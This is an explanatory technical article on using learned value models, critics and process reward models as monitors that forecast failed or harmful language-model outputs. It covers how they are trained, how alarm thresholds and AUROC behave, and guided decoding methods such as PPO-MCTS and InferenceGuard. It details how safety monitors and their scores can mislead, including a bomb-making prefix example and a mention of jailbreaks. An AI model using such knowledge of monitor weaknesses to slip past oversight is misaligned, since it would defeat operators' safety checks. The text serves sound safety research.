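# Learned value models as early predictors of harmful or failed language model outputs

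## What is a value model, and what would it mean to use one as a monitor?

A value model is a learned function that reads an unfinished piece of text and estimates how good the finished text will be. Value models mostly come from reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by rewarding its better outputs, and developers usually discard them once training ends. They might also be useful as monitors. When a language model is partway through a long answer, or an agent built on one is partway through a task, an operator might be able to use the value model's score to predict that it will end badly while there is still time to stop it, start again or call in a person.

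### Text as a series of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, appends it and repeats. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes this process in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, also called the prefix. The action is the next token. The policy is the rule that gives each action its probability, which here is the language model. The reward is a single number given to the whole output once it is complete, such as 1 if a maths answer matches the key and 0 if it does not, or a classifier's rating of how toxic the text is. The same terms apply to agents, but their prefix also includes the actions they have taken and the outputs of their tools.

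The value of a prefix is the average final reward if this policy carries on from there:

V(prefix) = E[final reward | prefix, the policy continues]

When the reward is either 0 or 1, the value is the chance of success. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) distinguishes the single outcome of one run from a value, which averages over all the outcomes that may still follow. An answer that ended badly may therefore have had a high value at its midpoint.

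Suppose the prompt is to find the price of twelve pens when three cost £2. The policy first works out how many packs of three make twelve, which it gets right 60% of the time, and then multiplies that number by £2.

```
Prompt                               V = 0.64
├─ 0.60  "That is four packs"        V = 0.90
│        ├─ 0.90  answers £8         reward 1
│        └─ 0.10  slips              reward 0
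└─ 0.40  "That is six packs"         V = 0.25
         ├─ 0.25  corrects itself,
         │        answers £8         reward 1
         └─ 0.75  answers £12        reward 0
```

The values are calculated backwards from the second step. After that step nothing is left to average over, so the value equals the reward. After "four packs" the chance of success is 0.90. After "six packs" it is 0.25 rather than zero because the policy sometimes corrects its mistake. The value at the prompt is the weighted average of these two chances, 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.64.

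The value at each point is thus the average of the values one step later, weighted by their probabilities, so true values do not drift up or down on average. In this example, the first step either raises the value by 0.26 or lowers it by 0.39, and the two changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities. A fall in value therefore reflects something in this particular text, which is partly why values are attractive for monitoring.

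The value of 0.25 depends on both the wrong step and the policy that continues from it. If a stronger model that always catches the mistake wrote the continuation, the same prefix would have a value close to 1. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) makes the general point that this value is the expected outcome under whichever policy writes the continuation, "not intrinsic prefix quality". The policy includes the sampling rule. If the software always picks the most probable token and nothing outside the model varies, each prefix can lead to only one outcome, so its true value is exactly 0 or 1.

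Nobody can write out the tree for real text, so the standard substitute is to let the policy continue from the prefix to the end several times and average the rewards. Each continuation is called a rollout. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, restored a simulator to a saved moment in a task, ran four randomly sampled continuations from it, and took the share that succeeded as the chance of success. With so few rollouts, the estimate can be far off. From the "six packs" prefix, whose true value is 0.25, all four would fail about 32% of the time, giving an estimate of 0. More rollouts make the estimate more precise, but each one requires generating a full continuation. A value model instead estimates the rollouts' average reward in one pass through a network.

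### Which scores are value estimates

Several kinds of learned score go by overlapping names, and not all of them estimate a value.

A reward model reads a prompt and a finished answer and returns a single score. Because the answer is complete, the score involves no prediction about text still to come. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common design, in which a small layer converts the network's hidden state (its internal representation of the text) at the last token into the score. Ordinary training ignores the layer's outputs at earlier tokens, and Nikulkov describes those outputs as noise. Running a reward model on half an answer therefore doesn't give the value of that partial answer.

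A critic is a value model that developers train alongside the policy during reinforcement learning. After each token, it estimates the outcome expected if the current policy continues from that prefix. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the critic with the reward model, which stays frozen to keep the training target fixed. The critic has to keep learning because the expected outcomes change as the policy changes.

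A critic's output is often not a probability, which matters when choosing an alarm threshold. In the widely used algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation), as Liu and colleagues describe it, each token also carries a penalty for drifting from the original model, so the critic predicts future reward minus future penalties. The reward may also have no natural zero. Training a reward model on human preferences between pairs of answers determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to both scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged. A critic trained on such rewards would presumably have the same problem, so a score of −2 might not mean the same thing on different prompts.

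A value head is a small output layer that turns the hidden state at each token into one number. A critic normally has a value head, but a developer can also attach one to a model that never went through reinforcement learning. Its predictions apply to the policy whose outcomes it was trained on.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states without changing the model. It can score every token, and the simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the hidden state and maps it to a number between 0 and 1. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that a probe on the generating model's own hidden states needs no extra pass through the network. A probe learns to predict whatever its labels record, so one trained on how the model's own outputs ended is a value estimator for that model.

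The term "process reward model", or PRM, causes the most confusion. A PRM scores a worked solution at the end of each step, but the literature uses the term for two quantities. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the probability that the step is correct, and acknowledges in a footnote that others use it for the probability that the solution will eventually be correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) adopts the second meaning, which is effectively a value. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping the terms separate, because a PRM judges the current step and a value model predicts future success. It also observes that developers who label steps by rollout build the principles of a value model into something they call a PRM. The name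 is therefore a poor guide to what a score means, which depends on which outcomes the score was trained to predict and who or what wrote the text that led to them.

### Recognising, forecasting, ranking

The earlier prefix that ends in "six packs" contains a mistake, so a model that recognises faults should flag it with full confidence. A forecast for the same prefix gives a 25% chance of success. Both are right because they measure different things. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness for whole prefixes, so that after the first error, every longer prefix is also incorrect. A value, however, can climb back to 1 if the policy corrects itself. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates the mismatch with a wrong step that scores high because the policy later corrects it and a right step that scores low because the policy later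 makes a mistake.

Forecasting is especially useful when the text so far contains nothing for a detector to recognise. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, give the example of a reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector of unsafe text may pass it because no dangerous instruction has appeared yet, although most plausible continuations are harmful. In conversations that serve a task, such as making a booking, failure often doesn't come from a single bad turn. *TRACER* (2026) therefore frames its problem as predicting whether the dialogue is moving towards failure, regardless of how good the latest turn is. De Negri and colleagues call the first token of a failure its onset, and they count an alarm as early warning only if it comes before the onset and as detection if it comes after, however soon.

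Ranking possible next steps requires less of a score, since only the order of the candidates matters. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) describes a search that keeps the partial solutions with the highest value. But this search can keep a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position and discard one that raises it by 0.20 from a weak position. The paper proposes subtracting the value before the step from the value after it. The difference, called the advantage, measures the effect of the step alone.

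A monitor can likewise be set to respond to the level of the value or to a change in it. An alarm on low value will go off before the first token whenever the policy rarely solves the problem. An operator may want that warning, or may find it a nuisance because it gives no information about this particular answer. An alarm on a sudden fall would not go off for the hopeless problem, but it would catch the "six packs" step.

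It also matters whether a value model predicts failure or harm. An output fails if it does not complete the task, and it is harmful if it damages someone. A refusal to explain bomb-making fails the user's request but hurts nobody, while a clear and accurate explanation succeeds at the task and is dangerous. A value model learns to predict whatever its reward measured, so one trained on task success could rate the explanation highly all the way through. Kavumba and colleagues replace the reward with a harm score, so that a high value signals danger, and they average over continuations from a pool of models. Harm can also happen before the output ends. A user may already have read the dangerous paragraph, or an agent may already have deleted the files, and later steps can't undo that. A forecast of the final outcome misses this kind of harm unless the reward accounts for it.

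### What counts as a good alarm

Let the policy attempt the pen problem 100 times, and suppose the proportions in the tree come out exactly.

| First step | Runs | End right | End wrong | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four packs | 60 | 54 | 6 | 0.90 |
| Six packs | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.25 |

Suppose also that a monitor uses the true values after the first step. The most common summary of its performance is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) expresses it as the probability that a random bad case gets a worse score than a random good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 36 bad runs and 64 good runs form 2,304 pairs. The bad run has the lower value in 1,620 of them, the two tie in 624, and the bad run has the higher value in 60, so the AUROC is (1,620 + 312) /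 2,304, or about 0.84. It is below 1 even though the monitor's values are exactly right, because the outcome is still partly open after one step. No other score based only on the prefix could do better at that point.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It is perfect here because 90% of the runs with a value of 0.90 succeed, as do 25% of those with a value of 0.25. If the two scores were 0.55 and 0.45 instead, their order and the AUROC would stay the same, but anyone who read the scores as probabilities would badly underestimate the danger after "six packs".

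An operator has to choose a threshold for acting on the score. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the value is below 0.5. It catches 30 of the 36 bad runs, but it also flags 10 of the 64 runs that would have ended well, a false alarm rate of 16%. If each alarm stops the model, those ten good answers are lost. Every threshold that catches any bad runs in this example flags at least those ten, so an operator who can tolerate only a 5% false alarm rate can't use this score. A score can have a respectable AUROC even when no useful threshold meets the operator's limit on false alarms.

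Real monitors check each output repeatedly, so false alarms accumulate. Gao calculates that with a false alarm rate of 5% per check, and if the checks are independent, 40% of good outputs will have triggered an alarm after ten checks and 64% after twenty. The true figures are probably lower, because successive scores on one answer tend to be similar. Without an assumption about how the checks depend on each other, we can only say that the figure for ten checks is between 5% and 50%. De Negri and colleagues therefore count the share of healthy responses that trigger an alarm at any point, rather than the share of individual checks that do.

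AUROC for whole responses also doesn't measure timing. De Negri and colleagues compute it from the most suspicious token in each response, wherever that token falls, so a monitor that fires a hundred tokens before the onset of a failure can score the same as one that fires a hundred tokens after it. They therefore also report the distance from the onset to the first alarm. Measuring that distance requires a failure with an identifiable first token, such as a repetition loop or a harmful sentence. An answer that fails because the problem was too hard for the policy has no such token, and the nearest substitute is how much of the answer remained unwritten when the alarm went off.

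## How are critics, value heads and process reward models trained?

Training adjusts a value model so that its score for each prefix moves closer to a target. The ideal target would be the prefix's true value, but that is an average over all possible endings, most of which the policy never generates. Each training method therefore uses a substitute target, which determines what the trained model's scores mean.

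### Four targets for one answer

Suppose the policy answers the pen problem with the five tokens "Six", "packs", "cost", "£" and "12". The answer is wrong, so the final reward is 0. The table gives a half-trained critic's score for each of the five prefixes, along with the targets that different methods would set.

| Prefix ends with | Critic's score now | Final return, or 0-or-1 label | One-step target (λ = 0) | Blend (λ = 0.5) |
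|---|---|---|---|---|
| the prompt | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| "Six" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| "packs" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "cost" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "£" | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The return of a prefix is the sum of the rewards that follow it, which here is just the final reward. The simplest method fits every prefix to its return. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, write the loss as

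loss = Σ (V(prefix) − R)²

where R is the return and the sum runs over every prefix of every answer. A target of 0 looks wrong for the prompt, whose true value is 0.64. But 64% of the runs from that prompt supply a target of 1, and the score with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all the targets. The target is therefore right on average, or unbiased. It is also noisy. A thousand-token answer provides a thousand training examples but only one independent outcome. Most long prefixes occur only once in the training data, so the averaging has to happen across different prefixes that the network represents in similar ways.

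Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces the outcome with the critic's own score one token later:

target = reward for this token + γ × V(next prefix)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The table uses γ = 1. The method relies on a true value being equal to the average of the values one step later. After "Six" the target is 0.30, the critic's current score after "packs". Only the last prefix's target comes from the real outcome. The earlier targets fall in later updates, once the scores of later prefixes have fallen. Targets taken from the next score vary less from run to run because that score already averages over many endings. The drawback is bias, since any error in the next score becomes part of the target.

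Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two methods. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed it for simulated robots. It starts from the TD error δ, the change in the estimate after one more token, and adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

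critic's target = V(sₜ) + Aₜ

Here sₜ is the prefix before token t, and rₜ is the reward for that token. PPO makes the token more probable if the advantage Aₜ is positive and less probable if it is negative. With λ = 0, only the first error counts, which gives the one-step target. With λ = 1, the intermediate scores cancel, which gives the return as the target.

With λ = 0.5, the target at the prompt is a weighted average of five targets. Looking one, two, three and four tokens ahead gives targets of 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, and looking five ahead gives the real outcome, 0. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, so the average is 0.325. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for text of finite length, in which the real outcome has a weight of λ^(D−1) when D tokens remain.

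The outcome's weight in the first target can become tiny. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that most open-source versions of PPO use a default λ of 0.95. For a thousand-token answer, this gives the outcome a weight of about 6 × 10⁻²³, so the critic's early scores depend almost entirely on its own later scores. Some recent recipes set λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the answer's length in tokens and α is a constant. This keeps the outcome's weight near e^(−1/α), or about 0.51 when α is 1.5.

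The policy's advantages and the critic's targets can also use different values of λ. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) first used λ = 0.99 for both. The critic's explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of its errors to the variance of its targets, quickly approached 1, but the policy's training remained unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier scores, so the critic could match them without predicting outcomes well. The paper then changed the critic to λ = 1 and kept λ = 0.99 for the policy. Interpreting a saved critic's reported fit therefore requires knowing which targets it was measured against.

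When the reward is 0 or 1, the critic can treat the outcome as a class label. Training copies the label y to every prefix and minimises the cross-entropy:

loss = −[y ln V + (1 − y) ln(1 − V)]

Cross-entropy loss also has its minimum at the true chance of success, but it penalises confident mistakes more. A score of 0.99 on an answer that fails gives a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.98 under squared error. Venkatraman and colleagues use cross-entropy and saw a small improvement over squared error in early experiments. *Start Classifying* (2026) likewise proposes classification instead of the usual squared error on a target that includes the critic's own estimates.

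For agents, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) skips tool outputs, which the policy did not write, and links the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next. *Li²SAO* (2026) states that the skipped positions receive no value loss. A monitor built from such a critic should ignore its scores within a tool's output and wait for the policy's next token. *SAPO* (2026) reads values only at the boundaries before and after each agent response, which leaves a monitor even fewer places to check.

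### What a PPO critic's number means

PPO's drift penalty keeps a critic's score from being a plain chance of success, even when the critic learns from the final return. As Liu and colleagues set it out, every token carries the reward

rₜ = −β × ln(policy's probability for the token / reference model's probability)

and the last token also receives the reward for the finished answer. The reference model is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the size of the penalty.

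Suppose β is 0.15, the value that Liu and colleagues used for one task, and the logarithm averages 0.4, so each token lowers the total reward by 0.06 on average. Without discounting, a five-token answer that is certain to succeed has a value of 1 − 5 × 0.06 = 0.70 at the prompt and 0.94 just before its last token, so the value rises even though the chance of success stays the same. With a hundred tokens left, an answer that is certain to succeed has a value of 1 − 6 = −5, while one that is certain to fail with five tokens left has a value of −0.30. A fixed threshold between these last two values would stop the answer that is certain to succeed and let the failing one continue.

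Discounting also makes the score depend on how many tokens remain. Schulman and colleagues note that the discount factor γ largely determines the scale of the value function. With γ = 0.99 and no penalties, an output that is certain to succeed has a value of only about 0.007 when 500 tokens remain. Qi and colleagues say that γ = 1 is common for language models, so this distortion is probably rarer than the distortion caused by the penalty.

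Some PPO code rescales the reward too. Liu and colleagues describe one version that subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation. If 64% of answers succeed, the reward becomes 0.75 for success and −1.33 for failure, and the "six packs" prefix, which has a 25% chance of success, scores −0.81. An operator who has the two constants can convert these scores back to probabilities. Another version divides the rewards in each training batch by that batch's standard deviation, and the factors are unknown once training ends. Liu and colleagues found action values in the tens in their PPO models. To use such a critic as a monitor, an operator would have to compare its scores with observed outcomes at different positions and reset the thresholds.

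Recent critics are often easier to interpret. Qi and colleagues and Venkatraman and colleagues give a single reward at the end and use no discount. The drift penalty can go directly into the policy's loss, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, which keeps it out of the return. An ordinary value head's output is still unbounded, and in a test by Qi and colleagues it predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. They pass the output through a function that keeps it within that range, so it can be read as a probability, though it may still be inaccurate.

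### Correct steps and successful prefixes

A PRM can use the same kind of network as a critic but differs in its labels. *Reinforced MLLM* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning for models that handle images as well as text, describes process rewards as rewarding good intermediate steps even when the solution does not fully reach its goal. Labels for these steps can come from people, rollouts or another model.

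Human annotators read a solution and mark each step as right or wrong. They would mark "four packs" right and "six packs" wrong, regardless of the steps that followed. This is slow, and hard problems need expert annotators.

Rollouts don't require annotators, but with eight from the end of each step, a ten-step solution needs eighty continuations. One convention labels each step with the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, which estimates the value. Another labels the step correct if any continuation succeeds. Since the policy recovers from the wrong step "six packs" a quarter of the time, at least one of eight continuations would succeed about 90% of the time, and the step would usually be labeled correct. On a very hard problem, this convention can also label a sound step incorrect. If the policy succeeds only 5% of the time after such a step, all eight continuations fail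 in about 66% of cases.

A judge model reads the solution, sometimes with a reference answer, and labels each step as an annotator would. This method needs no continuations, but the PRM learns whatever mistakes the judge makes consistently. Zhou and colleagues write that evaluating intermediate steps accurately is a major obstacle to automating process rewards, and that the field has no standard criteria for doing so.

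A value depends on which policy continues the answer, but the correctness of a step does not. Suppose a policy writes five correct steps on a problem it almost never finishes. A perfect step-correctness model would mark all five correct, while a perfect value model would score the answer low from the start. An operator should therefore train on step labels to find mistakes and on outcomes to predict failure. Rollout labels also work for predicting failure, as long as the rollouts come from the policy the operator will monitor.

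### Why there is often no critic to reuse

Many developers of reasoning models no longer train a critic. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, which compares several answers to the same prompt:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If five of eight answers to the pen problem are right, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29, and the same advantage applies to every token in the answer. The token "Six" is therefore penalized no more than the "£" that follows it. The group mean estimates the value of the prompt alone, and training produces no network that could score a partial answer.

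*DeepSeek-R1* gives several reasons for using GRPO instead of PPO. PPO's critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a great deal of memory and computation. Besta and colleagues describe a standard PPO system as holding four language models at once, of which only the policy and the critic are trained. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that PPO was sensitive to λ. On a set of maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95 and came close to it when λ was 1.

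The paper also argues that a model that reasons at length may later revise or contradict what it first wrote, which makes it harder to predict the final reward from a partial answer. A prefix still has a true value when the policy often changes course, but that value will tend to stay near the prompt's value for longer, so even a perfect critic would give a monitor less information early on. The comparison with GRPO doesn't show how well a critic can predict in these conditions, because it measures the policy's results, and with λ = 1 the critic supplies only a baseline to subtract from the reward.

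Other developers soon dropped the critic too. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists open attempts to reproduce the model, most of which used GRPO, though a few, such as Open-Reasoner-Zero and TinyZero, used PPO. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls methods without a critic the default for language models, and Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community has "largely abandoned critics". Developers who do train a critic usually discard it after training.

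### Recipes that still train one

Several 2026 training methods use a critic again, often for agents. An agent's runs vary greatly in length, and GRPO cannot use a group until its slowest run ends. With a critic, the policy can learn from one run per prompt as soon as that run finishes. Hou and colleagues built their method for this purpose and report its use in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. They first pretrain the critic at large scale, then update it twice for every policy update. In their tests, a smaller model trained this way solved 29.8% of the software repair tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 27.0% when trained with a version of GRPO that had the same safeguard against outdated data.

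Qi and colleagues used one answer per prompt and matched or beat a group-based method on models of up to 30 billion parameters. *EasyPPO* (2026) keeps the critic and tries to stabilise its training. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes generative critics and reports that they scale better with model size than conventional critics. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses a critic in the third of its reinforcement learning runs on a small model.

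Whether training a critic saves computing time overall depends on the number of runs in each update. Wei and colleagues compared PPO, which trains a critic, with GRPO, which does not, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO with 128 runs per update performed as well as GRPO with 512 and used about a quarter of the computing time. With 2,048 runs per update, the two methods performed equally well, and GRPO used 18–29% less computing time. Critics are therefore most attractive when each run takes a lot of computing time, which is also when an early warning would save the most.

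The renewed use of critics may not last, however. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trains agents without a critic, using one run per prompt, and *SPO++* (2026) also omits the critic. An operator without a critic can still train a value head afterwards, since return regression and cross-entropy need only saved outputs and their outcomes. *Limite 1B* similarly trained its critic offline for about 500 updates before using it.

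### Critics that see the solution

Most recipes use the critic only during training, so developers can give it information that the policy will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function. It estimates V(prefix, z), where z might be the reference solution, or the other attempts at the same prompt together with their rewards. They exclude from z anything that depends on the token being evaluated, such as the rest of the same answer or its reward, because that could bias the policy's updates.

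They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task, using ordinary critics, privileged critics and, where there was a group, the group mean. In sudoku, the privileged critic read the completed grid. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself to judge whether a half-filled grid can still lead to a solution, and the policy did worse with it than with the group mean. The policy did best with the privileged critic, and the extra information helped more in sudoku than in the other tasks. In a task that involved predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the privileged critic read three sibling attempts and their rewards instead of a solution. The ordinary critic again fell slightly short of the group mean, while the privileged critic beat it. The experiments were small, with two or three repetitions of each run, but the privileged critic also explained more of the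 variation in rewards in every setting.

The extra information need not change the quantity that the critic estimates. Qi and colleagues point out that the prompt already determines the reference answer, so the ideal value of a prefix is the same whether or not the critic sees the answer. With the answer supplied, the critic does not have to infer it. Likewise, if the policy is fixed, sibling attempts do not affect how the current attempt will end, but they provide evidence of how hard the problem is.

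A privileged critic cannot run unchanged at deployment because part of its input is missing. If a reference solution existed for a user's question, there would be little need to generate an answer. The operator could generate sibling attempts, using several times the compute, but computing their rewards would require a way to check answers that is usually available only in training. Leaving the extra input blank would have unpredictable effects on the critic's scores because it was never trained on such text. The operator could instead train a second value model on the same runs without the extra input, perhaps using the privileged critic's scores as less noisy targets. The second model's accuracy would need to be tested separately, since good results with the solution in view are weak evidence of performance without it.

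The same problem affects other recent critics. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the critic for terminal tasks reads the hidden tests that will grade the work. *CaPtain* (2026), which trains robot agents in a simulator, gives its critic the exact physical state of the scene, but withholds counts of the agent's own actions, such as failed calls. Among runs with the same starting state, adding these counts raised the critic's AUROC from 0.773 to 0.862 for predictions made before the robot had grasped anything. The developers left them out because they showed how much time had passed, and the critic began to penalize the agent for stopping to look at the scene. A monitor could keep the counts because it does not penalize actions during training.

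## Can a critic kept from training steer text away from bad outcomes?

A developer who keeps the critic after training can use it to guide the policy as it generates text. In value-guided decoding, the software generates several possible continuations, the critic scores them, and the software keeps those with the highest scores. The results give indirect evidence about whether a critic can be used for monitoring, because if its scores for unfinished text were only noise, choosing by them would improve the finished text no more than choosing at random.

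Researchers steered text with learned predictors before they used critics to do it. In 2021, Yang and Klein's FUDGE steered a language model with a classifier that predicted from a prefix whether the finished text would have a desired attribute. In 2023, Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding used a value function trained on a reward model's scores. Liu and colleagues instead used the critic that PPO had already trained alongside the policy.

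### Tree search with a PPO critic

The PPO-MCTS method generates text using Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead technique used in the Go program AlphaGo. Before writing each token, it builds a small tree of possible continuations by repeating four stages 10 to 50 times, depending on the task.

1. Select: starting from the current prefix, follow the most promising tokens until reaching a prefix that the search has not yet examined.
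2. Expand: add the policy's most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. Evaluate: score the prefix with the critic, without generating a rollout.
4. Back up: pass the score back along the path, updating the average value and the number of visits at every prefix on it.

The software then picks the next token according to how often the search visited each option. The selection stage follows the token a with the largest value of

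Q(s, a) + c × p(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

Here s is the prefix, s′ is the prefix with token a added, p is the policy's probability for that token, N is the number of visits and c is a constant. Q is the search's current estimate of the return after a, including the drift penalty. The second term favours tokens that have high probability under the policy and that the search has seldom tried.

In one of the paper's examples, the policy must give a positive ending to "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one". The policy's most probable next token is "bad", which leads to a negative sentence. Suppose c is 8 and the search has visited the prefix 16 times. If "bad" has a probability of 0.40, 11 visits and a Q of 0.2, its total is 0.2 + 1.07 = 1.27. If "person" has a probability of 0.10, 3 visits and a Q of 0.9, its total is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.70. This is the higher total, so the search tries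 "person" next.

The standard algorithm starts every untried token at a Q of zero, but PPO values can be in the tens. If a token already tried has a Q of 20, an untried one with a probability of 0.10 totals only 3.2 in this example, and the search skips it. Liu and colleagues therefore start each untried token at its parent's value in PPO-MCTS. With a parent value of 20, the total becomes 23.2, and the search can select the token. Without this change, the outputs became much more repetitive, and the best success rate on positive sentiment was 7 percentage points lower.

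The paper tested the method on four tasks, each time against ordinary sampling from the same PPO policy. In the first, a GPT-2 model wrote up to 20 tokens to continue a prompt with the opposite sentiment. Search raised the success rate from 52% to 87% for positive endings and from 65% to 91% for negative ones. In the second, search lowered the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt from an average of 0.188 to 0.124, a 34% drop. The gains on the other two tasks were small. When the policy wrote background facts for a question-answering model, that model's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 59.1%. A chatbot's average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, and its win rate with human judges was 5 points higher.

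Steering also made the text less relevant to the prompt. Human judges more often preferred the sentiment of the searched text, but for negative endings they found it more relevant in only 30% of comparisons, while they found the ordinarily sampled text more relevant in 50%.

The comparisons on positive sentiment help separate the critic's contribution from the search's. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

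| Method | Positive endings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best of n finished texts, chosen by the critic | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best of n finished texts, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Critic scores each next token, no tree | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| PPO with 4 times more training steps added | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| PPO with 9 times more training steps added | 86.3% | 4.12 |
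| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the critic | 86.7% | 3.42 |

The paper's main comparison tests best-of-n by using the critic to choose among finished texts, which gives no improvement. Choosing with the reward model works much better, so the comparison understates best-of-n. The critic probably chooses poorly because PPO doesn't train it to match the reward on complete text. Longer training gives results nearly as good as the search, but the text becomes less fluent.

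Tree search with the reward model accounts for 29 of the 34 points gained. The critic adds about 6 more and improves fluency. This is evidence that the critic has learned something about unfinished text, but the 34-point gain overstates how much. The texts were only 20 tokens long, and by a simple estimate, a search with 50 repetitions per token is about 100 times slower than ordinary sampling.

### A search with a safety budget

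Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, use a critic to avoid harmful responses. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget, 10 in the experiments, and subtracts a cost for unsafe content as the text grows:

budget left = (previous budget − safety cost of the new token) / γ

With γ = 1 and a starting budget of 10, costs of 3, 4 and 5 would leave 7, then 3, then −2. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, so the critic scores a prefix together with the budget it has left. Any response that exhausts the budget receives an infinite penalty in the theory and a large finite one in practice.

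The critic is a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that reads the internal states of a 7-billion-parameter policy. One output predicts whether any budget will remain at the end, and the other predicts how badly the response will do its task. The search extends its candidates by 32 tokens at a time. It heavily penalises any candidate whose predicted chance of staying within budget is 0.5 or less, and ranks the others by how well they are predicted to do the task. If no candidate is acceptable, the search tries again and blocks the failed candidates' tokens from the positions where they appeared.

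The paper proves that an optimal policy for this problem is "almost surely" safe, meaning safe with probability 1. Any positive chance of exceeding the budget would make a policy's expected cost infinite, because the penalty is infinite. A policy with a finite expected cost therefore exceeds the budget with probability zero.

This result needs several assumptions:

- Safety costs are never negative, so a response can't earn back what it has spent.
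- The policy's internal states preserve everything that determines the costs and the next state.
- Task costs are bounded and non-negative, and the costs and transitions satisfy technical continuity conditions.
- An optimal policy with a finite expected cost exists, which requires that a response within budget is possible.

The experiments appear to violate the first assumption, since the average safety costs for InferenceGuard are below zero. More importantly, the theorem applies only to an exactly optimal policy. The working system has a learned critic, a limited number of candidates and a finite penalty, so the theorem gives no guarantee for its responses.

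Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety questions, and counted a response as safe if its total cost stayed within the budget. Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, gave safe responses 29% of the time. InferenceGuard raised this to 88% without the critic and 91% with it. For Beaver-7B, which already had safety training, the rate rose from 76% to 99.7% without the critic and 100% with it.

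As with PPO-MCTS, the search contributed more than the critic. An ordinary beam search on Alpaca, which keeps the best-scoring candidates after each block of text, reached only 62% with the same budget rule and twice as many candidates. The retries after failed candidates therefore probably account for much of the difference. The whole procedure took 71 seconds per response, compared with about one second for Alpaca alone.

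The measured safety rates also depend on a single cost model. It supplied the training labels, guided the search, and classified the finished responses as safe or unsafe, so any harmful response it failed to detect would count as safe. The paper leaves jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) to future work.

### Long reasoning and agents

Guiding reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens is a harder test for a value model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report the clearest positive result in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a value model of 1.5 billion parameters afterwards, on 2.5 million maths solutions, rather than reusing a critic from training. To make the data, they cut reasoning traces at random points, had a small DeepSeek model finish them, and labelled every token of each continuation by whether it led to a correct,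 incorrect or unfinished answer. This method needs only one continuation from each cut and does not require dividing the reasoning into steps.

To solve a new problem, the small DeepSeek model writes blocks of 4,096 tokens. The search samples two continuations of each partial solution and keeps the better one. At the end, it adds up the value scores of the finished solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The tests covered 120 problems from four mathematics competitions and allowed the equivalent of 256 solutions per problem.

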